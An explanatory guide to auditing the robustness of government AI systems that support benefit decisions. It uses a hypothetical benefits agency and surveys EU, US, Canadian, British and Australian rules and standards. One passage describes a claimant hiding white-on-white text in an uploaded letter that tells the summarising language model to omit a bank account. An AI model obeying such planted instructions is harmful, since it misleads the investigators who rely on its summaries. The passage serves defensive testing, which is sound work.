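# Auditing the technical robustness of a government AI system: the tests to expect and what to conclude when they are missing

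## What robustness means for a system that supports official decisions

A decision-support system is software whose output informs a decision that an official formally takes. Government agencies use such systems to score applications, sort letters, summarise files and recommend next steps. Technical robustness is the system's ability to stay within stated limits of acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change, for instance when a data feed arrives incomplete or when this year's applicants differ from the people whose cases the developers used. An auditor judges whether there is good evidence that the system can do this.

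The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes one such system, a machine-learning model (software that derives its rules from past cases) that scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Requests with a high score go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them without seeing the score. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group, without telling the employee which referrals came from the model.

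A model's robustness matters even when an official makes the final decision. The official decides only the cases that arrive, while the model determines which cases get a closer look, usually with no official involved in that choice.

### The benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 40,000 claims a year. Its supplier built and runs a machine-learning model trained on the agency's closed cases. The model uses the data on each new claim, such as declared income, rent and household size, to give the claim a score from 0 to 100. Claims that score above 80 go to an investigator, and the agency holds payment until the investigator has finished. In a normal year, 2,000 claims (5%) score above 80. A second system, a language model of the kind that powers chatbots, writes a one-page summary of every file. Investigators read the summary first and, on a busy day, may read nothing else.

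The 5% results from a score threshold, which has been set at 80 since launch. If something pushes every score up by a few points, more people will be investigated without anyone having decided to investigate more.

The agency has written down what the system is for:

> The system identifies claims that probably contain an error affecting entitlement, so that an investigator can correct the error early. The investigator decides every case, and the system should cause as few enquiries as possible into correct claims.

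This is a good purpose statement because it names the user, the decision and a harm to avoid. The agency also keeps the contract, a description of the data and a user guide, but its folder for test results is empty.

The agency is not meant to depict the British department. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation. It answered that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Its advances model sends payment requests to staff for review.

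### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and cybersecurity

Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others, so the definitions matter. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes them from international standards. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, or to a value that people accept as true. At the agency, investigators might finish 100 flagged claims and find a real error in 30 of them. Reliability is performing as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions: the nightly scoring run finishes every working night of the year, and a claim that scores 62 on Monday scores 62 on Thursday. (It may be reliably wrong.)

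Robustness concerns how a system behaves when conditions change. Suppose the payroll data feed fails for a week and the income field reaches the model blank. A fragile system treats the blank as zero, finds a mismatch with the income the claimant declared, and flags many honest people. A robust one stops scoring those claims and sends them to an official for an ordinary check. NIST defines robustness as maintaining a "level of performance", so on a strict reading the second system has also failed, because it stopped scoring. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) instead defines robustness by acceptable behaviour. That definition suits a public service better because it allows a system to stop safely.

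Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts to make a system go wrong. For example, a claimant might upload a letter with white text on a white background that instructs the language model to leave a second bank account out of the summary. The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 15* sets it out, deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies separately from attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter what a system does. Owotogbe and colleagues count resistance to deliberate attacks as one form of robustness. An audit can use either classification, as long as someone has tested the system with hidden text of this kind.

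### When the score is wrong

For example, a claimant's correct claim might score 84 because she cleans offices for two employers whose payroll records overlap in a way that looks like undeclared income. The agency holds her payment, and the investigator opens the language model's summary. If the summary leaves out the letter in which she declared the second job, it reinforces the scoring model's mistake, and she must prove something that is already in her file.

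How much this harms her depends on the service around the model. In the British advances system, genuine claimants whom the model had flagged waited a median of one day longer than those whose requests went through automatically. A 2025 scheme run by HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, did far more harm. It compared Child Benefit records with airline data to find people who had moved abroad. HMRC suspended payment at once and asked for proof of residence by letter, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, that letter ran to 14 pages with more than 70 questions. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without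 warning.

Suppose instead that a claim scores 40 but does contain an error, because the claimant forgot to report that her partner moved in last spring. The agency takes no action, so payments continue and the overpayment grows, and the agency may later ask for all of it back. HMRC built its scheme because of errors like this. Child Benefit claimants formally have to reconfirm their eligibility only when the child turns 16, so a wrong payment could run for years.

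The agency can count false flags from closed investigations that found nothing, but it has no record of the errors the model missed, because nobody investigates claims below the cut-off. To estimate how many there are, it would have to check a sample of claims that the model did not pick, for example by using a random control group like the British department's.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the agency does not know its own figures for any of them. Suppose 4,000 of 40,000 claims contain an error. Picking 2,000 claims at random would catch about 200 of them. The British department reports that its model is around three times better than random selection. A model that good would catch 600 errors, miss 3,400, and put 1,400 people with correct claims through an investigation. It would sort 35,200 claims correctly, which is 88%, while a system that never flagged anyone would reach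 90%. Because a useful model can have lower overall accuracy than a system that flags no one, an auditor has to ask separately how many errors the model misses and how many correct claims it flags.

### Good marks in testing, trouble in service

Developers normally measure a model's performance on test data, which consists of closed cases with known outcomes. A good result can mislead, most simply when developers test the model on the same cases they trained it on, because it can do well by memorising the answers. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, which introduces a white paper by five European audit offices, Beckstrom warns that this inflates the performance figures and that the model then does worse on new cases.

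Keeping the test cases separate solves that problem only while new claims resemble old ones. When rents jump or a new law admits a new group of claimants, the agency faces a distribution shift, meaning that the cases it now receives differ from those used to develop the model. The old test result may still be correct for the old cases, but it may not hold for the new ones.

An average can also hide poor performance for some groups. The British department found that its advances model flagged people in some age groups more often, and that those flags were less often right. It decided to retrain the model. Daniel Lambauer, writing for the National Audit Office, says one cause is how agencies organise the work. Developers tend to optimise particular numerical scores and neglect other requirements, which the officials who own the system may never explain to them.

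Errors sometimes come from the service around the software. HMRC's scheme is a well-documented recent case, though it used data matching rather than machine learning. In the 2024 pilot, 54% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible claimants. Experienced staff had first searched payroll records for signs that a person still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of matches before anyone suspended a payment. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office, which did the matching, also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. The share of ineligible claimants fell to 38%.

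The payroll check had probably also been compensating for a gap in the data. When people flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and over the land border, the records showed only their outward journey, so they looked like emigrants. Without the check, more of them lost their payments.

The comparison of 54% with 38% is rough, as the National Audit Office cautions. HMRC attributes the fall instead to its decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. Whichever explanation is right, the pilot figure no longer applied to the service HMRC was running.

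### The tester and the auditor

Suppose a tester blanks out the income field in 500 closed claims, runs them through the agency's model again and reports that 35 of them newly crossed the cut-off. The test shows how the system behaved, but not whether 35 is tolerable or whether the result still holds today.

Those questions are for the auditor, who judges whether the evidence supports a claim made about the system. CAG of India's *General Standards*, the rules of that country's national audit office, describe all public-sector auditing as weighing evidence to see whether actual conditions match established criteria. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 100* (2025), the international standard, likewise counts criteria among the elements of a public audit. An audit criterion is the rule, standard or commitment against which the auditor compares the findings. For the blank-income test, the auditor would want to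 know whether the 500 claims resembled the current caseload, whether the supplier has changed the model since, and whether anyone had set a limit on acceptable crossings beforehand.

Owotogbe and colleagues, who drew up requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier publications and put them to 128 practitioners, stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to every other kind. Thorough tests of blank income fields, for example, do not show an agency how its model copes with a new benefit rule. Even an auditor who runs tests must still decide which kinds of change the results cover.

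### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can test depends partly on what the agency and its supplier let the auditor examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual distinctions between kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and observe outputs, which is enough to rerun closed claims or blank out a field. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate calculations, and train the model further to see what emerges. Outside-the-box access covers documents and records, including source code, training data, internal test results and information about how the service uses the output.

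*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Such access also lets the auditor reuse the same queries if the supplier replaces the model with one that takes the same inputs and gives the same type of output. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee that there are none, and the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thought to try. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

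For the invented agency, an auditor would probably learn more from records than from the model's weights. Much of the argument for white-box access concerns deliberate attacks and the hidden abilities of large models, so it applies more to the file summaries than to a scoring model that takes a modest list of facts about a claim. Auditors could not have discovered that HMRC had moved its payroll check by querying the Home Office's matching system, however many queries they ran, but they would have found it in the process records or by asking the temporary staff what they did first. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the result otherwise.

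### Why a clear purpose is necessary and proves nothing

Beckstrom suggests asking whether an agency has a clear goal for its system. The invented agency clearly does, and nobody can judge robustness without knowing the goal. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that robustness depends on how a system is used and is not a fixed property of the system. For each use, one has to specify what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). For example, a video filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. The operator of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

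Go back to the failed payroll feed, and say that flags at the agency jump from about 40 a week to 90. If the purpose were only to find as many errors as possible, this might count as acceptable, since more flags would catch a few more errors. The actual statement also asks for as few enquiries as possible into correct claims, and by that standard the week was a failure. Without the purpose, 90 is only a number. (Somebody still has to break the purpose down into robustness claims, each of which names a version of the system, the conditions and a measure.)

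The purpose statement is not evidence that the system is robust. It describes what the agency wants, so it would read the same if the agency replaced the model with a random number generator. The standard definition of validation, which NIST quotes, is confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. The purpose supplies those requirements, but the evidence has to come from observing the system run under the conditions in question.

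Even when a stated purpose includes a number, someone has to check whether it is met. The Targeted Case Review programme checks Universal Credit claims at risk of being wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions expected 24% of the claims it examined under the programme in 2024-25 to be incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that, after the claims were checked, the figure was 20%.

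The invented agency has not measured how well its system works. Its auditor can read a precise statement of what the system is for, but cannot yet tell whether it does that job with complete data, let alone when the payroll feed is down. Whether the agency had a duty to find out depends on the rules that apply to it.

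## The rules and standards that say what testing is due

A missing test is a failing only if somebody had a duty to run it or had promised to. The auditor therefore needs an audit criterion before drawing any conclusion. The auditor looks first to law that binds the agency or its supplier, then to policy that a central government office imposes on departments, and then to the contract and the agency's own commitments. Technical standards and published good practice have the least force, unless a law, policy or contract makes them compulsory. The order matters because an agency that skipped a test required by statute broke the law, while skipping a test that was only recommended was at most unwise.

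### The EU AI Act: which systems and what duties

For a decision-support system, the AI Act's testing duties depend on whether the Act classes the system as high-risk. Some high-risk systems are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are "stand-alone" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by field. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services as one of these fields. It includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Separately, providers of general-purpose AI models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate those models, including by deliberately attacking them.

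If the invented benefits agency were in the EU, its scoring model would probably be high-risk, even if the supplier argued that it only picks claims for checking and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but not one that profiles individuals. A score computed from someone's income, rent and household size is almost certainly profiling. The file summaries have a better case for exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes into service, and an auditor should ask for that document. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this duty while simplifying registration.

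In the European Commission's text, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its contact with people and other systems, so the article covers a payroll feed that goes blank. Backup and fail-safe plans count as ways of achieving robustness. Developers of a system that keeps learning in service must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. The agency could face this problem if its model kept learning from investigated claims alone, because investigators examine only the claims the model flags.

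The article sets no minimum score and lists no tests, so someone has to decide case by case what is "appropriate". Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. This is probably the most useful rule in the Act for an auditor. A report that the model "performed well" on 500 claims with blank income fields does not satisfy the rule if nobody had decided in advance how many changed outcomes were too many.

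Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics for accuracy and robustness. The documentation must also contain test logs and, in the European Commission's text, reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

### Who has to do it, and who holds the evidence

Nearly all these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Being based outside Europe does not exempt a supplier (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). An agency that builds its own model becomes the provider, and one that substantially modifies a system it bought can become one too.

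An agency that only uses a high-risk system is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor how the system operates and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act does not require deployers to run their own robustness tests.

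Even with the Act fully in force, an empty folder at the hypothetical agency would not by itself show a breach, because the supplier should hold the signed test reports. The agency should have the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested and validated the system, and any known circumstances that could affect them. If the agency's user guide covers neither, the auditor can ask the supplier for both.

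It is less clear whether the supplier has to answer. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act). A national audit office would not normally be such a body, so its access depends on its own statute and on the contract. A contract without an audit-access clause is therefore a problem well before anyone disputes a test result.

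### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A high-risk system already in use normally stays outside the rules until someone significantly changes its design, so a private company with an unchanged system could have no deadline. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

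| A stand-alone high-risk system for a public authority | High-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Its type and model first reach the market or enter service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| They did so earlier, and the design stays the same | By 2 August 2030 |
| They did so earlier, and the provider significantly changes the design in March 2028 | From that change |

The relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the market or entered service, so an agency that buys an unchanged older product in 2029 could still rely on the 2030 date.

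The meaning of "significant change" is less clear. The recitals of the original Act equate it with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system may never have had such an assessment, which makes the definition hard to apply. Replacing the agency's scoring model with a different kind of model would probably qualify, but retraining the same model on last year's claims might not. The auditor needs the supplier's version history because the legal deadline may depend on the changes it records.

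### Federal agencies in the United States

Executive policy already requires American federal agencies to test their AI systems. The director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out this duty in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually cited as M-25-21. The memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It applies only to the federal executive branch, not to the state agencies that run many American benefits programs.

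AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's decision or action. These include deciding who is eligible for benefits and detecting fraudulent use of government services. An official can rebut the presumption only in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

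It is debatable how the phrase "principal basis" applies at the invented agency. An investigator makes the final decision on each claim, which suggests that the score is only one input. But the agency holds the payment as soon as a claim scores above 80, and the score is the entire basis for that action. It is less clear whether the file summaries are a principal basis, and the auditor would have to find out how often investigators read anything besides them.

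Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and prepare plans to reduce its risks. Both the tests and the plans must reflect the outcomes expected in the real world. Vought requires an agency that lacks access to the supplier's code, model or data to test by other methods, such as querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving the supplier evaluation data and getting the results back.

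Sending in queries is the better alternative, because the agency sees every answer itself. An agency that hands over its test cases has to trust the supplier to run them on the version in service and to report all the results. It can hardly reuse the cases afterwards, because the supplier could train on them. The memorandum's advice on procurement addresses that danger by encouraging agencies to check that suppliers are not relying on test data to train their systems.

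Like Article 15, the memorandum sets no pass mark and lists no robustness tests, although it includes outputs that are "not robust" among its sources of risk. Its closest requirement to robustness is that agencies must design monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, later changes to the system, and changes in its context or data. If a new benefit law changes an agency's caseload, the agency should therefore have some way to detect the shift. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

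An agency can lawfully have skipped the testing in a few situations, each of which leaves paper behind:

- Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it.
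- A written determination that the use is not high-impact takes it outside the minimum practices altogether.

As far as law and policy allow, agencies must publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, or state that they have none. An auditor who finds no tests can ask for the certificate, waiver or determination that explains their absence. If there is none and the use is high-impact, the use does not comply and the agency must safely discontinue it. "Safely" matters for a benefits agency because switching off the scoring model without a replacement would let overpayments grow until claimants owed large debts.

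### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada's federal rule is the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that help officials make administrative decisions as well as systems that replace them. Before launch, a department must test the data and the model for unintended bias and other factors that may unfairly affect outcomes, and it must then monitor outcomes on a schedule. An impact assessment places each system on one of four levels, and the higher levels bring further duties such as peer review and contingency plans. The testing rule is mainly about fairness, but a blank income field that sends honest claimants to an investigator fits its wording well enough. (Ontario has its own AI directive for provincial bodies.)

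The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and much of what binds a department is ordinary public law. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) advises departments to test a tool fully before deployment and to check it regularly once it is live. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The Department for Work and Pensions' description of its advances model is one of these records. The standard does not require testing, but if a record describes tests, the auditor can compare that description with the files.

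Australia's Digital Transformation Agency issues the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, whose second version took effect in December 2025 and requires impact assessments for certain uses. The agency's separate technical standard for government AI, from 2025, is more useful to an auditor. It covers a system from design to retirement, and its testing stage includes robustness, reliability and whether the system behaves as specified. An auditor should check how far the policy, or the audited agency's own decision to adopt the standard, makes that stage compulsory.

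### What the technical standards add and lack

Technical standards could supply the detail that "appropriate level" leaves out. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard (one published in the EU's *Official Journal* to support a law) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

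The robustness standard is still at an early stage. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness. The committee has since reorganised the series. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for Part 5 from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

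Anyone who looks up the old number can easily be misled, because DIN's entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although the abstract is about transparency. If a supplier's contract promises conformity with prEN 18229-2, the auditor has to establish which draft the parties meant, and should not treat the promise as evidence of robustness testing.

International standards are more advanced but narrower. The ISO/IEC 24029 series begins with an overview, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). Part 2, whose scope appears in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds. For example, a tester could show that no error of up to 2% in the income field can push a particular claim's score above 80. Part 3, which ISO/IEC circulated as a draft for comment,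 covers statistical methods. With these, a tester would try thousands of such errors and estimate how often they push a claim's score above 80.

The series gives auditors a vocabulary and a way to check whether a tester's method could support the conclusion drawn from it. It is written for neural networks, but a model that scores a short list of facts about each claim may well be a set of decision trees. The statistical approach carries over easily to such models. A general method also cannot determine that a late payroll feed matters more at a benefits agency than a 2% error in income, or how many wrongly held payments are tolerable.

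Tamponi and colleagues make the same criticism of the planned European standards. In its request for standards, the Commission recognised that providers need a range of technical options to assess in light of a system's purpose, but the planned standards focus on covering all sectors and lack that detail. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding layers of standards that build in context. Until such layers exist, conformity with a general standard would show that a provider followed a sound process, but the auditor would still have to ask whether the tests suited the service.

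AESIA's guide is more concrete, although it is not legally binding. In one example, a system sorts reports made to the authorities into true and false. Testers take equal numbers of each, randomly change 5% of the words to create close copies, and check whether the system treats the copies consistently. According to the guide, the result holds only for inputs close to the samples tested. The guide also assigns measures to both the provider and the deployer, which makes it a reasonable source for an auditor who needs a criterion before the European standard is available.

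### What the audit offices' catalogues cover

Public audit offices have also written catalogues, based on what an auditor can request and check. The white paper by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which Beckstrom introduces, covers a machine-learning project from its management and data through model development to use in production. It has no single section on robustness. An auditor using it would ask whether the developers kept test data separate from training data, whether the model performs as well in production as it did in development, and whether anyone monitors the incoming data for changes and knows when to retrain the model.

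The US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* in 2021. It sets out key practices, questions and audit procedures for governance, data, performance and monitoring. The performance section treats the components of a system separately from the system as a whole. At the invented agency, the scoring model and the summary tool might each pass their own tests while the service fails, because a poor summary can reinforce a wrong score. Under monitoring, an agency should establish how much drift in its data and model is acceptable, where drift means gradual change away from the conditions under which the developers built and tested the system.

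Neither catalogue binds the agency under audit or sets pass marks. They are most useful for deciding what to request and for showing that a request is normal. An agency may well object that the auditor wants robustness evidence only out of personal interest, but that objection is weaker when several national audit offices have been looking for the same things for years.

### When no binding AI rule applies

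Many agencies are outside all the binding AI rules, at least for now. An agency in the EU whose unchanged system entered service in 2024 may have no high-risk duties until August 2030, and M-25-21 does not cover American state agencies. Under ISSAI 100, auditors can still draw criteria from sound principles and best practice as well as from law, and should make the criteria available to readers.

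General law still applies. European data-protection law, for instance, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and administrative law usually requires a decision to rest on relevant facts. These rules seldom mention testing a model, so they work better as criteria for judging what happened to claimants than for judging what testing should have been documented.

The contract is often a better source of testing requirements. It may include acceptance tests, a duty to report model changes, or a promise to meet a named standard. If the invented agency's contract requires the supplier to demonstrate performance before each new version goes live, the missing reports are a breach of contract, or at least a sign that the agency never enforced the requirement. If the contract doesn't mention testing, an auditor can ask how the agency expected to know what it was buying.

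The next standard is the agency's purpose statement, which sets the aims of finding probable errors and sparing correct claims. The agency chose these aims itself, so an auditor can fairly hold it to both and ask what evidence management has that the system achieves either. The statement gives no figures, so it would be unfair to read into it afterwards a limit of, say, 1,000 mistaken enquiries a year.

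Good practice can supply part of what is missing if it was available when the agency made its choices, it suits this kind of system, and the auditor tells the agency at the start which sources the audit will use. The EU Act, the American memorandum, the Canadian directive and the British playbook all call for testing before a system goes into use. An agency that used a model to hold people's payments would therefore struggle to argue in 2026 that nobody could have expected it to test the model first. The sources do not agree on how many changed outcomes are too many, because hardly any of them address the question. An auditor can therefore criticise an agency for not testing or not setting limits in advance, but cannot borrow a numerical limit from elsewhere and fail the agency against it.

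An auditor would be wrong to call a gap in the agency's records a breach of duties that do not begin until August 2030. The auditor can still compare the records with Annex IV and report that the agency would not be ready by then, which is useful to know while there is still time to renegotiate the contract.

For the invented agency, a fair criterion might be that management should have had evidence that the system achieves its stated purpose under the conditions it is likely to meet. This evidence would be due before management relies on the model and after each significant change to it, and would be judged against limits set beforehand. The purpose comes from the agency, and the rest comes from practice that several governments share. The criterion is still too general to test because the conditions, measures and limits are not specified.

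## Turning a stated purpose into claims that can be tested

No single test can settle whether a system "achieves its purpose under the conditions it is likely to meet". A tester can settle something narrower, for example whether version 3.2 of the scoring model ever scores a claim when the payroll data are missing. Owotogbe and colleagues call a statement of this kind a robustness claim. It names the system or component, the conditions, the acceptable behaviour and the acceptance criterion, which is the threshold that separates a pass from a fail. (It is a statement about the system and has nothing to do with a claimant's claim for benefit.)

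All four parts are necessary. "The model is robust to missing data" names no version, no amount of missing data and no limit, so a supplier could defend it after almost any result. Owotogbe and colleagues also advise auditors to start from the robustness claim rather than from whichever test is available. A supplier with a toolkit that adds random noise to inputs will probably report how the system handles random noise, even if the failure that hurts claimants is a late payroll feed.

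Engineers of safety-critical systems do something similar when they write an assurance case, an argument backed by evidence that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes how they break each claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a monitoring report. The invented benefits agency has a top-level claim, its purpose statement, but no smaller claims or evidence to support it.

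### From one purpose statement to five robustness claims

The agency should do this work before it tests anything. If it has not, the auditor can draft the robustness claims and ask the agency to correct them. The agency's managers must still choose the limits, because they are accountable for the service. The work has six steps.

1. Take the purpose statement apart. The agency's statement contains four commitments: to find claims that probably contain an error, to find them early, to leave every decision to an investigator, and to make few enquiries into correct claims.
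2. List the conditions of use that these commitments imply. The model can find errors early only if payroll and rent data arrive before the nightly run. Investigators can decide a case only if they have time to read more than the summary.
3. List what can realistically change or break. Incident logs, complaints and the staff who handle the claims are better sources for this than a textbook. At the agency, the payroll feed sometimes stops, employers round income differently, rents rise, some files run to 80 scanned pages, and investigators have busy days.
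4. Describe the acceptable behaviour in words. When payroll data are missing, the agency accepts that the model stops scoring, but it does not accept that the model treats a blank as zero.
5. Choose a measure and fix the acceptance criterion.
6. Name the version. For the scoring model, this includes the cut-off of 80. For the summary tool, it includes the underlying language model, its settings and the agency's standing instructions to it, since a change to any of these can change the summaries.

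The result might look like this, with invented limits:

| Subject | Version | Conditions | Acceptable behaviour | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful flags | Scoring model 3.2, cut-off 80 | The past year's claims, with complete data | Enough enquiries find an error to justify the rest | At least 25% of flagged claims contain an error, and the agency finds at least 500 errors a year this way |
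| Small data differences | Scoring model 3.2, cut-off 80 | Recorded income is off by up to 2%, too little to affect entitlement | The claim stays on the same side of the cut-off | At most 0.25% of all claims change sides |
| Missing payroll data | Scoring model 3.2 and its data feed | The feed is late or blank for up to a week | The model gives no score, and an official makes an ordinary check | The model scores none of these claims, and officials check 95% of them within five working days |
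| Complete summaries | Summary tool 1.4 | Files of up to 80 pages, including scans | The summary contains every declared fact that affects entitlement and invents none | At most 2% of summaries omit such a fact, and at most 2% invent one |
| Real decisions by investigators | The whole service | A busy day, and a summary with an error in it | The investigator finds the error in the file | Investigators catch at least 90% of such errors |

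A tester could check whether the flags are useful by comparing them with closed claims, and whether investigators catch errors by placing known ones among ordinary summaries. The row on missing payroll data also depends on having enough staff. The agency receives about 770 claims a week, and a week without the feed would send all of them to officials for an ordinary check, when investigators normally receive about 40. If officials don't have time to check them, the model may fail safely while claimants still wait for a month.

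The table omits the danger of hidden instructions in uploaded letters because the agency's security team tests for them. It also omits the effect of a future benefit law because nobody can test that until parliament has written the law. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to state and justify such exclusions. Without a written reason, a reader cannot tell whether an omission was deliberate.

### Setting a limit when no rule gives one

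To set the share of flags that must be right, the agency could start from the harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose its managers decide, after talking to claimants' groups, that correcting one error early justifies at most four enquiries into correct claims. Then at least one flag in five, or 20%, must be right.

Let *b* be the benefit of correcting an error early, *h* the harm of a needless enquiry, and *p* the probability that a flagged claim contains an error. A flag does more good than harm when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means that *p* must exceed *h* / (*h* + *b*). If *b* is four times *h*, *p* must exceed one fifth. The agency needs only the ratio of *b* to *h*, which managers can usually discuss more easily than they can put a price on a family's anxiety about a held payment. The rule applies to each flag, not just to the average. If half the claims that score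 95 contain errors but only one in ten of those that score 81 do, the agency should raise its cut-off, even if the average across all flagged claims is above one fifth.

Auditors can get a firmer figure from the process that the system replaced. DTA's *Statement 26*, part of the technical standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, suggests that where no complete specification exists, an AI system can be compared with a reference such as manual processing or an earlier version of the system. Suppose staff at the audited agency used to pick 2,000 claims a year with a checklist, and 22% of those contained an error. If fewer than 22% of the claims the model picks contain an error, it has made the service worse.

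Agencies have to record this baseline while the old process is still running, and they have to keep using it. When the Australian Taxation Office designed models to select work-related expense claims, it found that they improved the selection of cases with a real problem by 19 percentage points over an older model. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audited the tax office's use of AI in 2025, found that later monitoring reports left the baselines out, so they could not show what difference the models had made.

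The agency may also have made a promise when it sought approval. If its business case said that the model would find 500 errors from the same 2,000 investigations, it promised 25%, and an auditor can hold it to that figure because the agency set it. The agency should normally take the strictest of the three candidate limits (20%, 22% and 25%). If the promise proves too hopeful, managers should go back to whoever approved the system rather than quietly lower the limit.

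A model that flagged only the 40 most obvious claims a year might be right every time, so the table includes a target of 500 errors found as well as the 25% target.

Percentages can also make a loose limit look strict. A 1% limit on small data differences would allow 400 of the 40,000 claims to change, and if all of them moved above the cut-off, investigations would rise by a fifth. The limit in the table, 0.25%, allows 100. The limits for summaries and investigators are also easier to judge together. If 2% of the 2,000 summaries that investigators read each year omit an important fact, and investigators miss a tenth of those 40 omissions, four people a year get a decision based on an incomplete picture. Managers can discuss whether four is tolerable much more sensibly than whether it is tolerable for investigators to catch 90% of omissions.

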